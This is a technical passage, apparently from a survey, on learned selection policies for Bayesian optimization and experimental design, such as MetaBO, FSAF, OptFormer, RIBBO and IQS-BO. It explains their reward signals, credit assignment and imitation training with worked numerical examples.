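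Reinforcement learning can make a predictor's confidence more reliable if the reward covers the confidence as well as the answer. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses a language model to forecast how much faster a rewritten GPU program will run. It measures whether the model's errors shrink as its stated confidence rises, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is the opposite. The untrained model scored 0.22. Training with a reward for correctness alone worsened the score to 0.52, and the model became confident in forecasts that were badly wrong. Adding a Brier term to the reward, which penalizes the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, brought the score to 0.05.

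Another solution is to train the predictor and the choice on separate signals. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts a small choosing network on top of a tabular model similar to TabPFN. Reinforcement learning changes only the choosing network, while the tabular model learns only from prediction errors. When the researchers let the reward signal change the tabular model too, performance on a task about locating hidden sources fell severely, apparently because the noisy signal destabilized the model. Even with the signals separated, the choosing network uses the tabular model's internal values, which can hold information that its predictions leave out, so someone who checks only the predictions may miss part of what drives the choice.

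### Position and training signal

The terms "learned surrogate" and "learned policy" describe where a component sits in the loop, not how it is trained. Iwata's kernel is part of the surrogate, but it is trained on the kind of signal we would expect for a policy. *IQS-BO*, by contrast, makes the choice itself but trains on known right answers for simulated functions rather than on how its runs turn out. The training signal also determines whether a method counts as consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a model for the effects of its deployed outputs.

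Optimization success can also shape a surrogate in smaller ways. Müller and colleagues chose their simulator's settings by how well the resulting optimizers ranked on seven validation search spaces. Wistuba and Grabocka chose FSBO's starting experiments with an evolutionary search for low regret on past tasks. People can read the results of both selections, a set of simulator settings and a list of experiments, whereas Iwata uses reward to train all the parameters of the kernel's neural network. *HyperBO+* (2022) proposes joint training of every component as future work, and such a system would be hard to classify by which part is learned. Describing an optimizer as a "Gaussian process with EI" is therefore incomplete without the objective used to train the kernel.

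## Selection policies trained on the outcome of whole runs

Iwata kept the acquisition formula and let rewards reshape the surrogate. Two years earlier, Volpp and colleagues had done the reverse in MetaBO. Their surrogate is an ordinary Gaussian process that the rewards never change, and a neural network takes the place of the formula. For each candidate x, the network takes five inputs and returns one number:

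score(x) = network[μ(x), σ(x), x, t, T]

Here μ and σ are the surrogate's mean and standard deviation at x, t is the number of the current experiment, and T is the total number of experiments allowed. The upper confidence bound (UCB) uses only μ and σ. Expected improvement (EI) also uses the incumbent, which isn't one of the network's inputs, so the network can't reproduce EI exactly even where EI would be the best rule.

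### How MetaBO learns to choose

Nobody can say in advance what the right next experiment is, so MetaBO learns by trial and error on functions that are cheap to evaluate, such as simulations or tables of old results. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a function from the training collection and set a budget.
2. Update the Gaussian process with the results so far and score every point of a coarse, evenly spread grid. Climb from the best few points to nearby peaks of the score, and add those peaks to the grid.
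3. Turn the scores into probabilities and draw the next experiment at random from the grid.
4. Evaluate the function there. The reward is the negative simple regret: zero if the run has found the optimum, and below zero otherwise.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out. After a batch of runs, adjust the network's weights so that choices followed by more reward become more probable.

In step 3, the probability of a point is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials over the whole grid. Three points with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The peaks added to the adaptive grid let training exploit what the network has already learned, while the fixed points keep it exploring. Step 5 updates the weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can shift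 the probabilities.

MetaBO uses the random draw only in training. Afterward, the weights are fixed, and ordinary code looks for the candidate with the highest score, as with EI. MetaBO therefore still has to search a continuous space for the maximum, which caused much hidden trouble for EI.

Computing the reward requires the true optimum, but only during training, and a rough value from a grid of evaluations is enough. Since the incumbent never gets worse, an experiment that fails to improve on it carries no penalty beyond the delay. The delay lowers the total reward because the policy is rewarded after every experiment, not just at the end. Volpp and colleagues chose this reward to favor fast progress, and suggest the negative logarithm of the regret for users who care more about getting very close to the optimum.

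### Experiments that identify the function

When rewards are summed over a run, an early experiment can raise the total by making better choices possible later. Volpp and colleagues built a family of one-variable toy functions to test whether MetaBO would learn to use early experiments this way. Each function has a wide bump centered at x = 0.2 with height h, and a very narrow peak at x = h, where h lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The curve is shifted down by 1. A search that steps across the interval will probably miss the peak, since a point 0.03 from the peak's center gets about 1 percent of its height.

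But the bump reveals where the peak is. An experiment at x = 0.2 returns h − 1, so a result of −0.25 means that h is 0.75 and the optimum is at x = 0.75. MetaBO learned to test near 0.2 first and then go to the peak. The regret in that example is 1.25 after the first experiment and practically zero after the second, so the total penalty stays at 1.25 however long the run is. The network learned a similar strategy for a second toy family, in which a wide bump and a narrow peak move together at a fixed distance.

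Volpp and colleagues call the first experiment in their toy example non-greedy, but a myopic optimizer that knew the task distribution would also start at x = 0.2. Averaged over all values of h, the result there is −0.25. Inside the range where the peaks lie, the average is about −0.83, because most attempts miss. The example therefore proves that the network can work out the location of the optimum from one result, but not that it gave up any immediate gain to do so.

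Better evidence comes from three standard test functions with random shifts and scalings. MetaBO consistently began with higher regret than a method that combines EI with predictions from earlier tasks, but then did better for much of the run. Volpp and colleagues infer that the network uses its first few experiments to identify which version of the function it is facing. They also tested two simpler explanations, using one baseline that added a map of past optima to UCB and another that mixed random picks from the past optima with EI. Both did worse than MetaBO, even though their settings had been tuned on the test functions themselves.

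### What each input contributes

The network can use the mean and standard deviation to balance exploitation against exploration, as UCB does, but without a fixed weight κ. It can also use the step number and the budget to change this balance during the run, exploring less as fewer experiments remain.

Location has the largest effect on what the network can learn. If optima in the training tasks tended to lie in one region, the network can give that region higher scores before any data arrive. It can also learn which places are informative to test, as x = 0.2 was in the toy family. The network doesn't receive earlier results as inputs and scores each candidate separately, so the result at 0.2 can influence the score at 0.75 only by changing the surrogate's mean at 0.75.

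In a hardware test, Volpp and colleagues tuned the four settings of a controller that balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. They trained the network in a simulation without friction, varying the masses and lengths by up to 25 percent around their measured values, and then used it unchanged on the real device. In simulation, when the masses and lengths fell to about half the measured values or less, the network no longer reached the required regret within 30 experiments. One likely cause is the limited range of pendulums it was trained on, and another is that light, short pendulums move faster and are harder to balance.

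Leaving location out gives a more general rule. Volpp and colleagues left it out for functions that shared only a limited range of length scales. They trained on problems with three variables and applied the same network to problems with four and five. A rule without location is much easier to inspect. At any given step and budget, its score depends only on the mean and standard deviation, so anyone can draw it as a contour map. UCB's contours are parallel straight lines, and any bend in the learned contours shows where the network departs from UCB. With location included, the map can differ at every point of the search space.

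### Scores that forecast future reward

*Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (Hsieh, Hsieh and Liu, 2021) introduced FSAF, whose inputs are the mean, the deviation, the incumbent and the fraction of the budget used. FSAF omitted location from the start.

FSAF also gives the score a definite meaning. Its network estimates a Q-value, the total reward to expect from testing this candidate now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. Q-values have to be consistent from one step to the next:

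Q(now, x) = reward + γ × (highest Q-value at the next step)

Training reduces the squared gap between the two sides. For example, if an experiment brings a reward of 1, the best next Q-value is 3 and γ is 0.9, the right side is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If the network estimated 3.0, training moves that estimate up towards 3.7.

The reward is the negative logarithm of the simple regret. Reducing the regret from 1 to 0.1 therefore earns as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas under MetaBO's usual reward it would earn ten times as much. A Q-value is a forecast that people can check against what happens, but in practice only on functions whose optimum they know.

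The "few-shot" in the name refers to adaptation. Before use on a new kind of problem, FSAF takes a few training steps on a small amount of data from similar problems, and its initial weights are chosen so that these few steps help a lot. A simple combination of Q-learning with this kind of adaptation failed, though. It beat EI on the training functions but had much higher regret than EI on standard test functions. Hsieh and colleagues put this down to overfitting and made two main changes:

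- They trained five networks together, with a term that keeps their weights from becoming identical. One network and five had almost the same training curves, but five did much better on new functions.
- They rewarded agreement with a demonstration policy based on a hand-written rule such as EI. Without it, training started more slowly and was less steady.

Hsieh and colleagues use the hand-written rule as a starting point that they want the network to surpass. Adaptation also adds to the record that someone needs to trace a decision, because FSAF has a new set of weights after every adaptation, while MetaBO has one set for a whole family of problems.

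### Choosing without a Gaussian process

Both methods inherit the weaknesses of the Gaussian process they are built on. *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes* (Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) removes the Gaussian process. Its neural acquisition process is a transformer that takes all the settings and results so far, the candidates, the step number and the budget, and outputs a score for each candidate. The reward after each experiment is the best value found so far. Within a single task, this reward differs from MetaBO's only by a constant, the value of the true optimum.

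The transformer has to learn from rewards what MetaBO gets for free from its surrogate, and the rewards contain little information. Only a new incumbent changes the reward. If a policy chooses at random, as an untrained one does, the tenth result has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the t-th result a chance of 1/t. The expected number of new incumbents in a run of T experiments is therefore

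1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T

which is about 4.5 for 50 experiments and only 5.2 for 100. Training doesn't cure this. A policy that finds the optimum almost at once produces even fewer new incumbents, so its runs offer even less to learn from.

Maraval and colleagues solved the problem by also training the same transformer to predict results held out from past datasets. Its training objective is the total reward plus a weighted measure of the probability it assigned to those results. The held-out results come from random splits of the data, not from the policy's own runs, because a good policy mostly tests similar points near the optimum.

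As a result, the network outputs both a probability distribution for each candidate's result and a score, but no formula connects the two. A chemist cannot use the distribution to work out why a candidate ranked first. The doubt about Iwata's kernel also applies to the distribution, because rewards and prediction errors adjust the same weights.

The network's design guarantees that a candidate's score doesn't change when past experiments are reordered or when other candidates are added or removed. The main practical restriction is that each new set of variables needs its own trained network. Maraval and colleagues trained separate networks for tuning machine-learning models, setting the 135 options of an optimization program, designing antibody sequences and simplifying circuits.

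### A small policy on a pretrained predictor

In POLAR, Huang and colleagues trained the policy that chooses among candidates separately from the pretrained tabular model. The policy has just two hidden layers of 128 units. For each candidate, it takes the tabular model's internal values and the fraction of the budget that remains, and returns a score. The policy also works, though less well, if the tabular model gets no further training.

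Huang and colleagues tested whether the internal values matter by giving the same small network a tabular model with random weights. On simulated optimization tasks, the final regret rose from 0.075 to 0.545, so the policy depends on what the tabular model has learned. At least some of that knowledge can be recovered. In a task about locating two hidden sources, they froze the trained system and trained a separate decoder to estimate the sources' positions from its internal values. The typical error was 0.04, compared with 0.26 for estimates based on the prior alone. Such a decoder can show what information was available to the policy, but not how the policy used it.

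### Rewards for information

In many experiments the aim is to learn an unknown quantity, and no result is better than any other. Statisticians call the choice of such experiments Bayesian experimental design. The usual measure of success is information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the unknown parameters θ. The standard method picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, updates the posterior and repeats. This method is as myopic as EI and often slow.

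Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, trained a network to maximize the expected information gain of the whole run. They illustrate how this differs from a myopic policy with the task of cutting a line from 0 to 1 at two points into pieces as equal as possible. A myopic policy cuts first at 1/2, and its best second cut is then at 1/4 or 3/4. The best pair of cuts is at 1/3 and 2/3, although either looks worse than 1/2 as a first cut.

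Calculating the information gain of a run directly would be too slow for training, so Foster and colleagues use a comparison. They draw the true parameters θ₀ and L decoys from the prior, simulate a run under θ₀, and compute

log [ p(results | θ₀) / average of p(results | θ) over θ₀ and the L decoys ]

Suppose the results have probability 0.08 under the true parameters and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 under three decoys. The average of the four probabilities is 0.03, so the score is log(0.08/0.03) = 0.98. If the results were impossible under all three decoys, the score would reach its maximum of log 4, or 1.39. A policy scores well if its experiments produce results that only the true parameters explain. On average, the score never exceeds the true information gain, and it approaches that gain as the number of decoys grows.

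This training often needs no trial and error. If the simulator is smooth, a computer can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would alter the score and adjust the weights directly. The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that the finished network maps past results straight to the next experiment without calculating a posterior. A person therefore has no prediction to read inside the loop, although someone with the simulator's formulas can compute the posterior separately.

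With two hidden sources on a plane and 30 measurements, the learned policy went through two phases that nobody had programmed. It first moved outward in a spiral, and once it got a strong signal, it took several measurements close together.

A smaller test by Foster and colleagues gives clear evidence of foresight, which MetaBO's toy functions do not. There is one source on a line, most probably near 0, and the policy has two measurements. Foster and colleagues could calculate exactly that the best myopic choice is to measure at 0. Their network first measured at about −0.4, which yields less information from that measurement but allows a better position for the second.

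In 2022, Blau and colleagues split the run's score into a reward for each experiment and trained a second network to estimate the rewards still to come, according to *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). A more recent system, ALINE, trains the policy together with a network that infers the parameters. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) reports that ALINE's choices are often poor under strict constraints, and adds a planning step during the experiment.

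*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IMBUE, which builds on ALINE and lets users supply a prior or data from earlier experiments after training. This information may be wrong, so a filter compares each item with the results so far and gives it a reliability score between 0 and 1. The policy uses only items that score above 0.5, and it uses none before the first result. IMBUE's reward is the increase in the log probability that its inference network assigns to the true parameters. If an experiment doubles that probability, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. This reward can be calculated during training because the runs are simulated and their true parameters are known.

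### How far ahead the credit reaches

The training signal depends on the reward and on how much of the reward that follows an experiment is credited to choosing that experiment.

| Policy | Main inputs | Reward | Credit for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBO | Surrogate's mean and deviation, location, step, budget | Negative simple regret after each experiment | Its own reward and later ones |
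| FSAF | Surrogate's mean and deviation, incumbent, fraction of budget used | Negative log of simple regret after each experiment | Its own reward and later ones |
| Neural acquisition process | All results so far, candidate, step, budget | Incumbent's value after each experiment | Its own reward and later ones |
| POLAR, main tests | Predictor's internal values, fraction of budget left | Rise in the incumbent or in the information score | Its own reward only |
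| Deep Adaptive Design | All results so far | Information gained over the run | The score of the whole run |
| IMBUE | All results so far, candidates, user's priors, earlier data | Rise in the log probability of the true parameters | Its own reward only |

POLAR's rewards add up to the improvement over the whole run, but in the main tests Huang and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which trains the network to maximize each choice's immediate gain rather than plan ahead. In an optimization task, the average of that gain is by definition the expected improvement (EI). An ideal network trained this way would pick the candidate with the highest EI under the task distribution, regardless of the remaining budget.

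POLAR still did better than EI calculated from the same predictor's forecasts. Since POLAR's training gives no credit for foresight, the advantage presumably comes from information that the predictor's internal values contain and its forecasts lose or distort. Zhao and colleagues' formula for IMBUE also credits each choice only with the rise at its own step. Other recent work does count later rewards. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits each measurement with everything gained from then until the end of the run. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) likewise trains its policy on cumulative information so that the policy can account for long-term effects.

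Ignoring later rewards makes the training signal less noisy, because those rewards also depend on many other choices and on chance. Whether it harms the policy depends on the task, as Huang and colleagues showed with a simulated pendulum. The policy applies 50 small pushes to learn three unknown numbers: how strongly gravity pulls the pendulum back, how fast friction slows it and how strongly it responds to a push. While the pendulum hangs at rest, a push gives no information about the first two. The policy has to get it swinging first, and those early pushes earn little immediate reward.

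Random pushes scored 1.39 on the information measure. A policy trained with credit for only the immediate reward scored 2.39, and one trained with credit for all later rewards scored 3.96. The two trained policies had the same architecture, simulator and reward per step, so a user who knew all three could not tell from them which policy had learned to prepare for later measurements.

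## Transformers trained on the records of other optimizers

A policy trained on rewards has to generate its own runs, and most of them contain little it can learn from. Records of other optimizers' runs already exist in large numbers. A network can learn from them much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next item. That item is often the experiment another optimizer chose, so the network learns to imitate that optimizer.

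### A forerunner trained on expected improvement

An earlier network learned from a rule's scores instead of its recorded choices. In *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network that takes the latest setting and result at each step, updates its memory and outputs the next setting. It has no separate surrogate or acquisition function. They drew the training functions at random from a Gaussian process.

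Chen and colleagues compared three training signals, each summed over the run: the raw results, the expected improvement (EI) of each chosen setting, and the actual improvement from each experiment. The network trained on raw results explored least and often missed the optimum. The one trained on EI behaved most like Spearmint, a standard Bayesian optimization package. Training on actual improvements worked about as well and required no Gaussian-process calculations.

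Those two came out so close because EI is an average of possible improvements, so the two sums have the same expected value if the surrogate is correct. Both measure how far the whole run is expected to raise the incumbent. Training on summed EI can therefore favor giving up some EI now to gain more later, which the EI rule never does.

The recurrent network had two practical limits. Each number of variables needed its own network, and training became difficult for long runs.

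### How OptFormer continues a record

*Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced OptFormer, a transformer with 250 million parameters. Its training data included about 750,000 runs from Google's Vizier service and 20 million runs generated by seven algorithms. These ranged from random search to Vizier's own Bayesian optimizer, which uses the upper confidence bound (UCB).

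OptFormer treats each run as text. A header describes the task, the variables and their ranges, and in the generated runs it also names the algorithm. The experiments follow as whole numbers from 0 to 999. In one example, the task is to choose an image classifier's learning rate, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² on a logarithmic scale, and one of two training methods. A learning rate of 0.0021 lies 83 percent of the way along its range and becomes 831. The first training method becomes 0. Accuracies run from 0 for the worst in the record to 999 for the best. The first experiment is therefore written as 831, 0, 0 and the second as 645, 1, 999, with separator marks between them. Because the header describes the variables, one network can handle tasks with different variables.

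Training raises the probability that the network assigns to each recorded number, whether it is part of a setting or a result. The network therefore learns to predict which setting the optimizer chose next and what result each setting produced.

A user chooses the algorithm to imitate by naming it in the header. On test functions, the imitations matched most of the seven originals in the average and spread of their best results after 100 experiments. The match was slightly worse for Vizier's optimizer, the most complicated of the seven.

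Chen and colleagues point out that pure imitation can at best do as well as the original. They therefore added a step that uses the network's other skill:

1. Draw 100 proposals from the imitated policy.
2. Have the network predict a probability distribution for the result of each.
3. Calculate EI from each distribution, as with a prior-data fitted network (PFN).
4. Run the proposal with the highest EI.

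The imitation of Vizier's optimizer did worse than the original, but with this step it did better. EI still helped when the researchers replaced the imitated proposals with random ones, but the results were worse than when it chose among imitated proposals. The step also makes the choice easier to trace. A chemist could work out why the winning proposal beat the other 99, though not why the network produced those 100.

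OptFormer can generate both settings and results, so it can also simulate how a run would continue. *Multi-Step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer* (Dery et al., 2022) uses these simulations to plan several experiments ahead, which a myopic rule cannot do.

### How closely the copies match

The Vizier records are private, so other groups could not repeat OptFormer's training. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Klein, Rakotoarison et al., 2026) introduced a public alternative, BBO-Pile. It contains 557,100 runs of 100 experiments each, from six optimizers on 3,095 tasks with 30 random seeds. Four of the optimizers are forms of Bayesian optimization, one is evolutionary and one is random search. Two benchmark collections supply 91.4 percent of the tasks, which limits their variety.

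Klein and colleagues trained transformers with 2 million to 80 million parameters on 200 million to 2 billion tokens, the units of text a transformer reads. As with OptFormer, the header names the optimizer to imitate. The largest model's runs were often close to those of the optimizer it imitated, both on new tasks and on some tasks with unfamiliar variables.

Model size mattered most for the harder details. On one image-classification task, the smallest model didn't keep up with an optimizer called CQR in the early experiments. The largest model needed about a billion tokens to match CQR closely on some tasks, and more training after that changed little. The match was weaker on mathematical test functions absent from training, and one collection of neural-network tuning tasks remained difficult at every model size.

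The prediction penalty fell only from 0.884 for the smallest model to 0.813 for the largest. The researchers estimate from a fitted curve that it would level off at 0.79 even with unlimited parameters and data, though they warn that the fit covers a narrow range. Some floor is unavoidable because even a perfect copy of random search can't predict the next random draw.

Similar progress curves are weak evidence of a good copy, since two optimizers can find equally good settings while proposing different ones along the way. Klein and colleagues also compared the proposals directly. They gave an original optimizer and its copy the same 40 results, drew 500 proposals from each, and plotted the distribution of every variable. The two optimizers' distributions became more alike as training progressed.

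This comparison checks one variable at a time, so it can miss differences in how the original and the copy combine variables. Suppose the original always pairs a high temperature with a high pressure and a low temperature with a low pressure, while the copy always pairs high with low. The plots for temperature and pressure could match perfectly even though none of the proposals did. The 40 results also came from the original's run, so the comparison doesn't show how the copy behaves after a history that the original would rarely produce.

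### Does a copy of an EI optimizer pursue EI?

One of the six optimizers in BBO-Pile is the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which models where good and bad settings lie and picks a setting that is much more typical of the good ones than of the bad ones. Klein and colleagues note that this method ranks settings in the same order as EI. A network that imitates TPE well therefore tends to choose settings with high EI, but it could do so in different ways.

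The transformer could simply copy the other optimizer's choices. Of the earlier candidates A and B, an EI optimizer picks B. If the transformer gives B a probability of 0.9, its training penalty is −log 0.9, or 0.105. That penalty is the same whether B succeeds or fails, and whether the remaining probability goes to A, which has only slightly less EI, or to a third candidate with none. So the penalty doesn't favor mistakes that keep EI high. A network could predict many choices with a rule of thumb, such as testing a moderate distance from the incumbent and away from earlier experiments.

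A network could also copy the procedure by calculating something like EI internally. This would help it predict choices on unfamiliar functions, where rules of thumb might fail. Michael Laskin and colleagues used a related idea in reinforcement learning in 2023. Their method, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer on the learning histories of other algorithms to reproduce the process of improvement and not just the final behavior. The BBO-Pile models' success with some unfamiliar variables is consistent with a copied procedure, but a good rule of thumb could also transfer.

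The numerical fault that LogEI repairs makes plain EI stall and propose random settings. Researchers could use this fault to test what a network learns from optimizer records. They could train the network on runs of both methods, labeled by name, and then give it a history on which plain EI stalls. If the network's proposals under the name "EI" also became random, it would have copied the program's behavior, including the fault. If the proposals still had high EI, that would suggest that the network had learned the target behind the program's choices.

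Even a network that calculated EI exactly would do so only when the header named certain optimizers. If the header named random search, the same parameters would produce proposals that do not depend on EI. It is therefore more accurate to say that the network can simulate an optimizer that pursues EI than that it pursues EI itself.

### Asking for a better run

Imitation by name leaves the user to decide which algorithm suits the task. If the names are simply removed, the network tends to imitate an average of good and bad optimizers. Song, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization*, replaced the name with a measure of success. Their system, RIBBO, attaches a number called the regret-to-go to each step of a recorded run. It is the total regret of all the experiments still to come:

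R_t = (y* − y_{t+1}) + (y* − y_{t+2}) + … + (y* − y_T)

Here y* is the best possible result and T is the number of experiments in the run. In training, the best result recorded for the task stands in for y*. Suppose that the best possible result is 10 and a run of four experiments gives 4, 7, 9 and 10:

| | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
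| Regret of that result | | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret-to-go in a training record | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret-to-go in use, after two experiments | 9 | 3 | 0 | | |

The network still learns by predicting the recorded choices, but it now also sees how well the rest of each run went. Bayes' rule shows what an ideal network would learn from this:

P(choice | history, R) ∝ P(choice | history) × P(R | history, choice)

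The first factor is how often the recorded optimizers made that choice. The second is how likely the requested regret is after that choice. Suppose the optimizers tested near the incumbent in 80 percent of runs and explored a new region in 20 percent. If 10 percent of the runs that tested near the incumbent and 40 percent of the runs that explored reached a certain low regret, both products are 0.08. Requesting that regret therefore raises the probability of exploring from 20 to 50 percent.

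Plain imitation uses only the first factor, which describes what optimizers do. The second factor depends on what their choices lead to. A network that also receives the regret-to-go as an input can predict the recorded choices better if it learns which choices tend to lead to success. The first factor still limits the network, since an ideal network would never make a choice that no recorded optimizer made in that situation. However, it can outperform every recorded optimizer by combining good choices from different ones.

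In use, RIBBO always sets the current regret-to-go to zero, the best possible value. After each result, it adds the new regret to all the earlier numbers, as in the table's last row, to keep them consistent with the run so far. Song and colleagues also tried starting with a chosen total and subtracting each regret from it. This performed poorly when the total fell below zero, because the training records contained no negative values. Their procedure requires the true optimum, which most laboratories don't know.

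Song and colleagues trained RIBBO on runs of seven algorithms, including a Gaussian process with EI. RIBBO matched or beat the best of the seven on six of eight problems. On a rover-path problem, the EI optimizer did better than RIBBO, possibly because its runs were slow to generate and made up a small part of the training data.

The researchers also varied the regret they requested at the start, and the regret of the resulting runs rose and fell with it. The parameters stayed the same, so the requested regret alone determined how strongly the system optimized.

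### A request based on the best of twelve runs

*ZeroShotOpt* uses a request that doesn't require knowing the true optimum. Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025) generated 1.6 million random functions with 2 to 20 variables and ran 12 versions of Bayesian optimization on each, combining six acquisition functions, including EI, LogEI and UCB, with two kernels. They then trained a transformer with 200 million parameters on the resulting runs, about 20 million in total.

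Each run has one regret value for the whole run, which depends on the best result that any of the 12 optimizers found on the same function. For a minimization problem, it is

R = √[(b − b*) / (m − b*)]

where b is the run's best result, b* is the best result of all 12 runs, and m is the median of the random starting results. If m is 10, b* is 2 and b is 4, then R is √(2/8), or 0.5. The user requests zero, which means doing as well as the best of the 12, and also states the number of experiments.

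The two systems score exploration differently. RIBBO adds up the regret of every experiment, so an informative test with a poor result worsens the run's total, whereas ZeroShotOpt counts only the best result, so the same test just uses up one of the run's experiments.

At each step, ZeroShotOpt generates four proposals, predicts their results and runs the one with the highest expected improvement. On standard test functions, it did about as well as the best of the 12 optimizers whose records it was trained on.

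### Requested success and expected success

Asking for a good outcome is different from choosing the setting with the best average outcome. Suppose one experiment remains. A safe setting will certainly improve the incumbent by 0.5, while a risky one has a 0.2 probability of improving it by 1 and otherwise doesn't improve it. Expected improvement (EI) is 0.5 for the safe setting and 0.2 for the risky one, so an EI optimizer picks the safe one.

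Suppose the recorded optimizers chose each setting half of the time. Every run that gained 1 had chosen the risky setting, so an ideal network asked for a gain of 1 would always choose it too, and its average gain would be only 0.2. The network imitates the runs that succeeded, including those that succeeded by luck. Re-ranking with EI, as ZeroShotOpt does, can correct this only if the proposals include the safe setting. Neither Song and colleagues nor Meindl and colleagues report a test for this effect, so we don't know how much it matters in practice.

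The request also complicates the link between training and goals. Meindl and colleagues call their method offline reinforcement learning, but training adjusts the network's parameters only to predict finished runs better. No reward depends on the results of the network's own proposals, so this part of the process counts as consequence-invariant training. A smaller part, the choice of how to scale results during use, does not, because Meindl and colleagues compared three ways and kept the one that optimized best.

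The trained transformer steers toward low regret because the user requests it in the input and the network has learned which choices tend to precede low regret. This target is partly visible, unlike that of a network trained on rewards. The user can read and change the requested number, but can't tell from the parameters how the network uses it to choose an experiment.

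## Selection policies trained on labelled simulated functions

RIBBO and ZeroShotOpt are trained on other optimizers' choices, including the bad ones. A simulator makes those optimizers unnecessary, because a program that draws a random function can evaluate it anywhere with almost no compute and identify the best of several candidates. Choosing an experiment then becomes a classification problem, in which a network is trained to predict the best candidate from the data. Nobody has to design a reward or simulate whole runs of the policy.

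*IQS-BO*, from October 2026, applies this idea to Bayesian optimization. It describes a 2023 method by Jonathan Lee and colleagues as its closest predecessor. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the best action in simulated decision problems.

### The best candidate as a label

Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random function from a simulator.
2. Pick some settings, usually between 4 and 128, and compute noisy results for them. The first settings are evenly spread, and later ones increasingly cluster around good results, as in a real run.
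3. Draw a set of candidates. About 70 percent cover the whole space, and 30 percent are small random changes to the three best settings so far.
4. Evaluate the function without noise at every candidate and record which one is best. This is the label.
5. Have the network give each candidate a probability of being the best. Adjust its weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the labeled candidate.

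In use, the program draws 512 new candidates for a problem with three or four variables. The network scores them in one pass, and ordinary code runs the candidate with the highest probability. The network can use the results alone or also take in predictions from a fixed surrogate such as a Gaussian process.

Proposition 1 of *IQS-BO* states what this training aims at. Let π be the list of true posterior probabilities that each candidate is the best, given the results so far and the simulator's range of functions. Let p be the network's list. Then

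average loss = average H(π) + average KL(π ‖ p)

The network can't change the entropy H(π), which is the average loss that remains even when p equals π, because the best candidate is still uncertain. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from outputting p instead of π, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose two candidates have true probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. A network that outputs these probabilities has an average loss of 0.62. One that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.79, and the difference of 0.17 is the divergence. Training can therefore lower the average loss only by bringing p closer to π on average.

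The result requires that the candidates depend only on the data and on chance. If the simulator always placed a candidate at the function's true peak, the candidates' positions would contain information about the peak that no laboratory has.

The network's guesses don't affect the function, the data or the label, so this is consequence-invariant training. Proposing several experiments at once complicates this slightly, because the network's first pick becomes part of the input for its second. The second guess counts only if the first pick was not the best candidate, and its target is π with the first pick removed and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4. But training gives the first pick no credit for making the second guess easier.

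### Most likely to be best

Candidate A from the earlier example has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and candidate B has 0.8 and 0.6. If their results are independent, the difference between them has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.6²) = 0.61. A is therefore better with probability Φ(0.3/0.61) = 0.69, so an ideal network trained on the target in *IQS-BO* picks A. Expected improvement (EI) picked B because B's rare successes are large. The *IQS-BO* target depends on how often a candidate wins, not by how much. The same is true of the probability of improvement, except that it compares each candidate with the incumbent rather than with the other candidates.

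People had used this target before without a trained network. *Optimization as Estimation with Gaussian Processes in Bandit Settings* (2015) based a hand-written rule on the probability that a setting is the optimum, and treated the results at different settings as independent to keep the calculation manageable. *LITE* (2025) gives a fast estimate of the same probability for Gaussian predictions.

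The answer also depends on which other candidates are in the set. Suppose the program adds two settings almost identical to A. The three share A's probability of 0.69, so each has 0.23, and B becomes the candidate most likely to be best. The network in *IQS-BO* can't represent this change, because it scores each candidate independently of the others, so the ratio between its probabilities for A and B is the same in every set.

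| | Each copy of A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, one A | 0.69 | 0.31 | A |
| True probabilities, three near-copies of A | 0.23 | 0.31 | B |
| Same ratio as with one A, three near-copies | 0.29 | 0.13 | A |

Near-copies are common, since about 150 of the 512 candidates cluster around the three best settings. Training cannot make such a network match π exactly. The network can at best learn scores that suit the typical amount of clustering in its training sets.

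### Exploration without an exploration term

A network without a surrogate explores even though its loss has no term that rewards exploration and it receives no estimate of uncertainty. It does so because its target, the probability π, measures how often each candidate is the best among the simulated functions that agree with the data. Far from all tested settings, the data rule out very little, so many of those functions have their best candidate there. Each new result rules out more of these functions, and the probability shifts toward settings near the best results.

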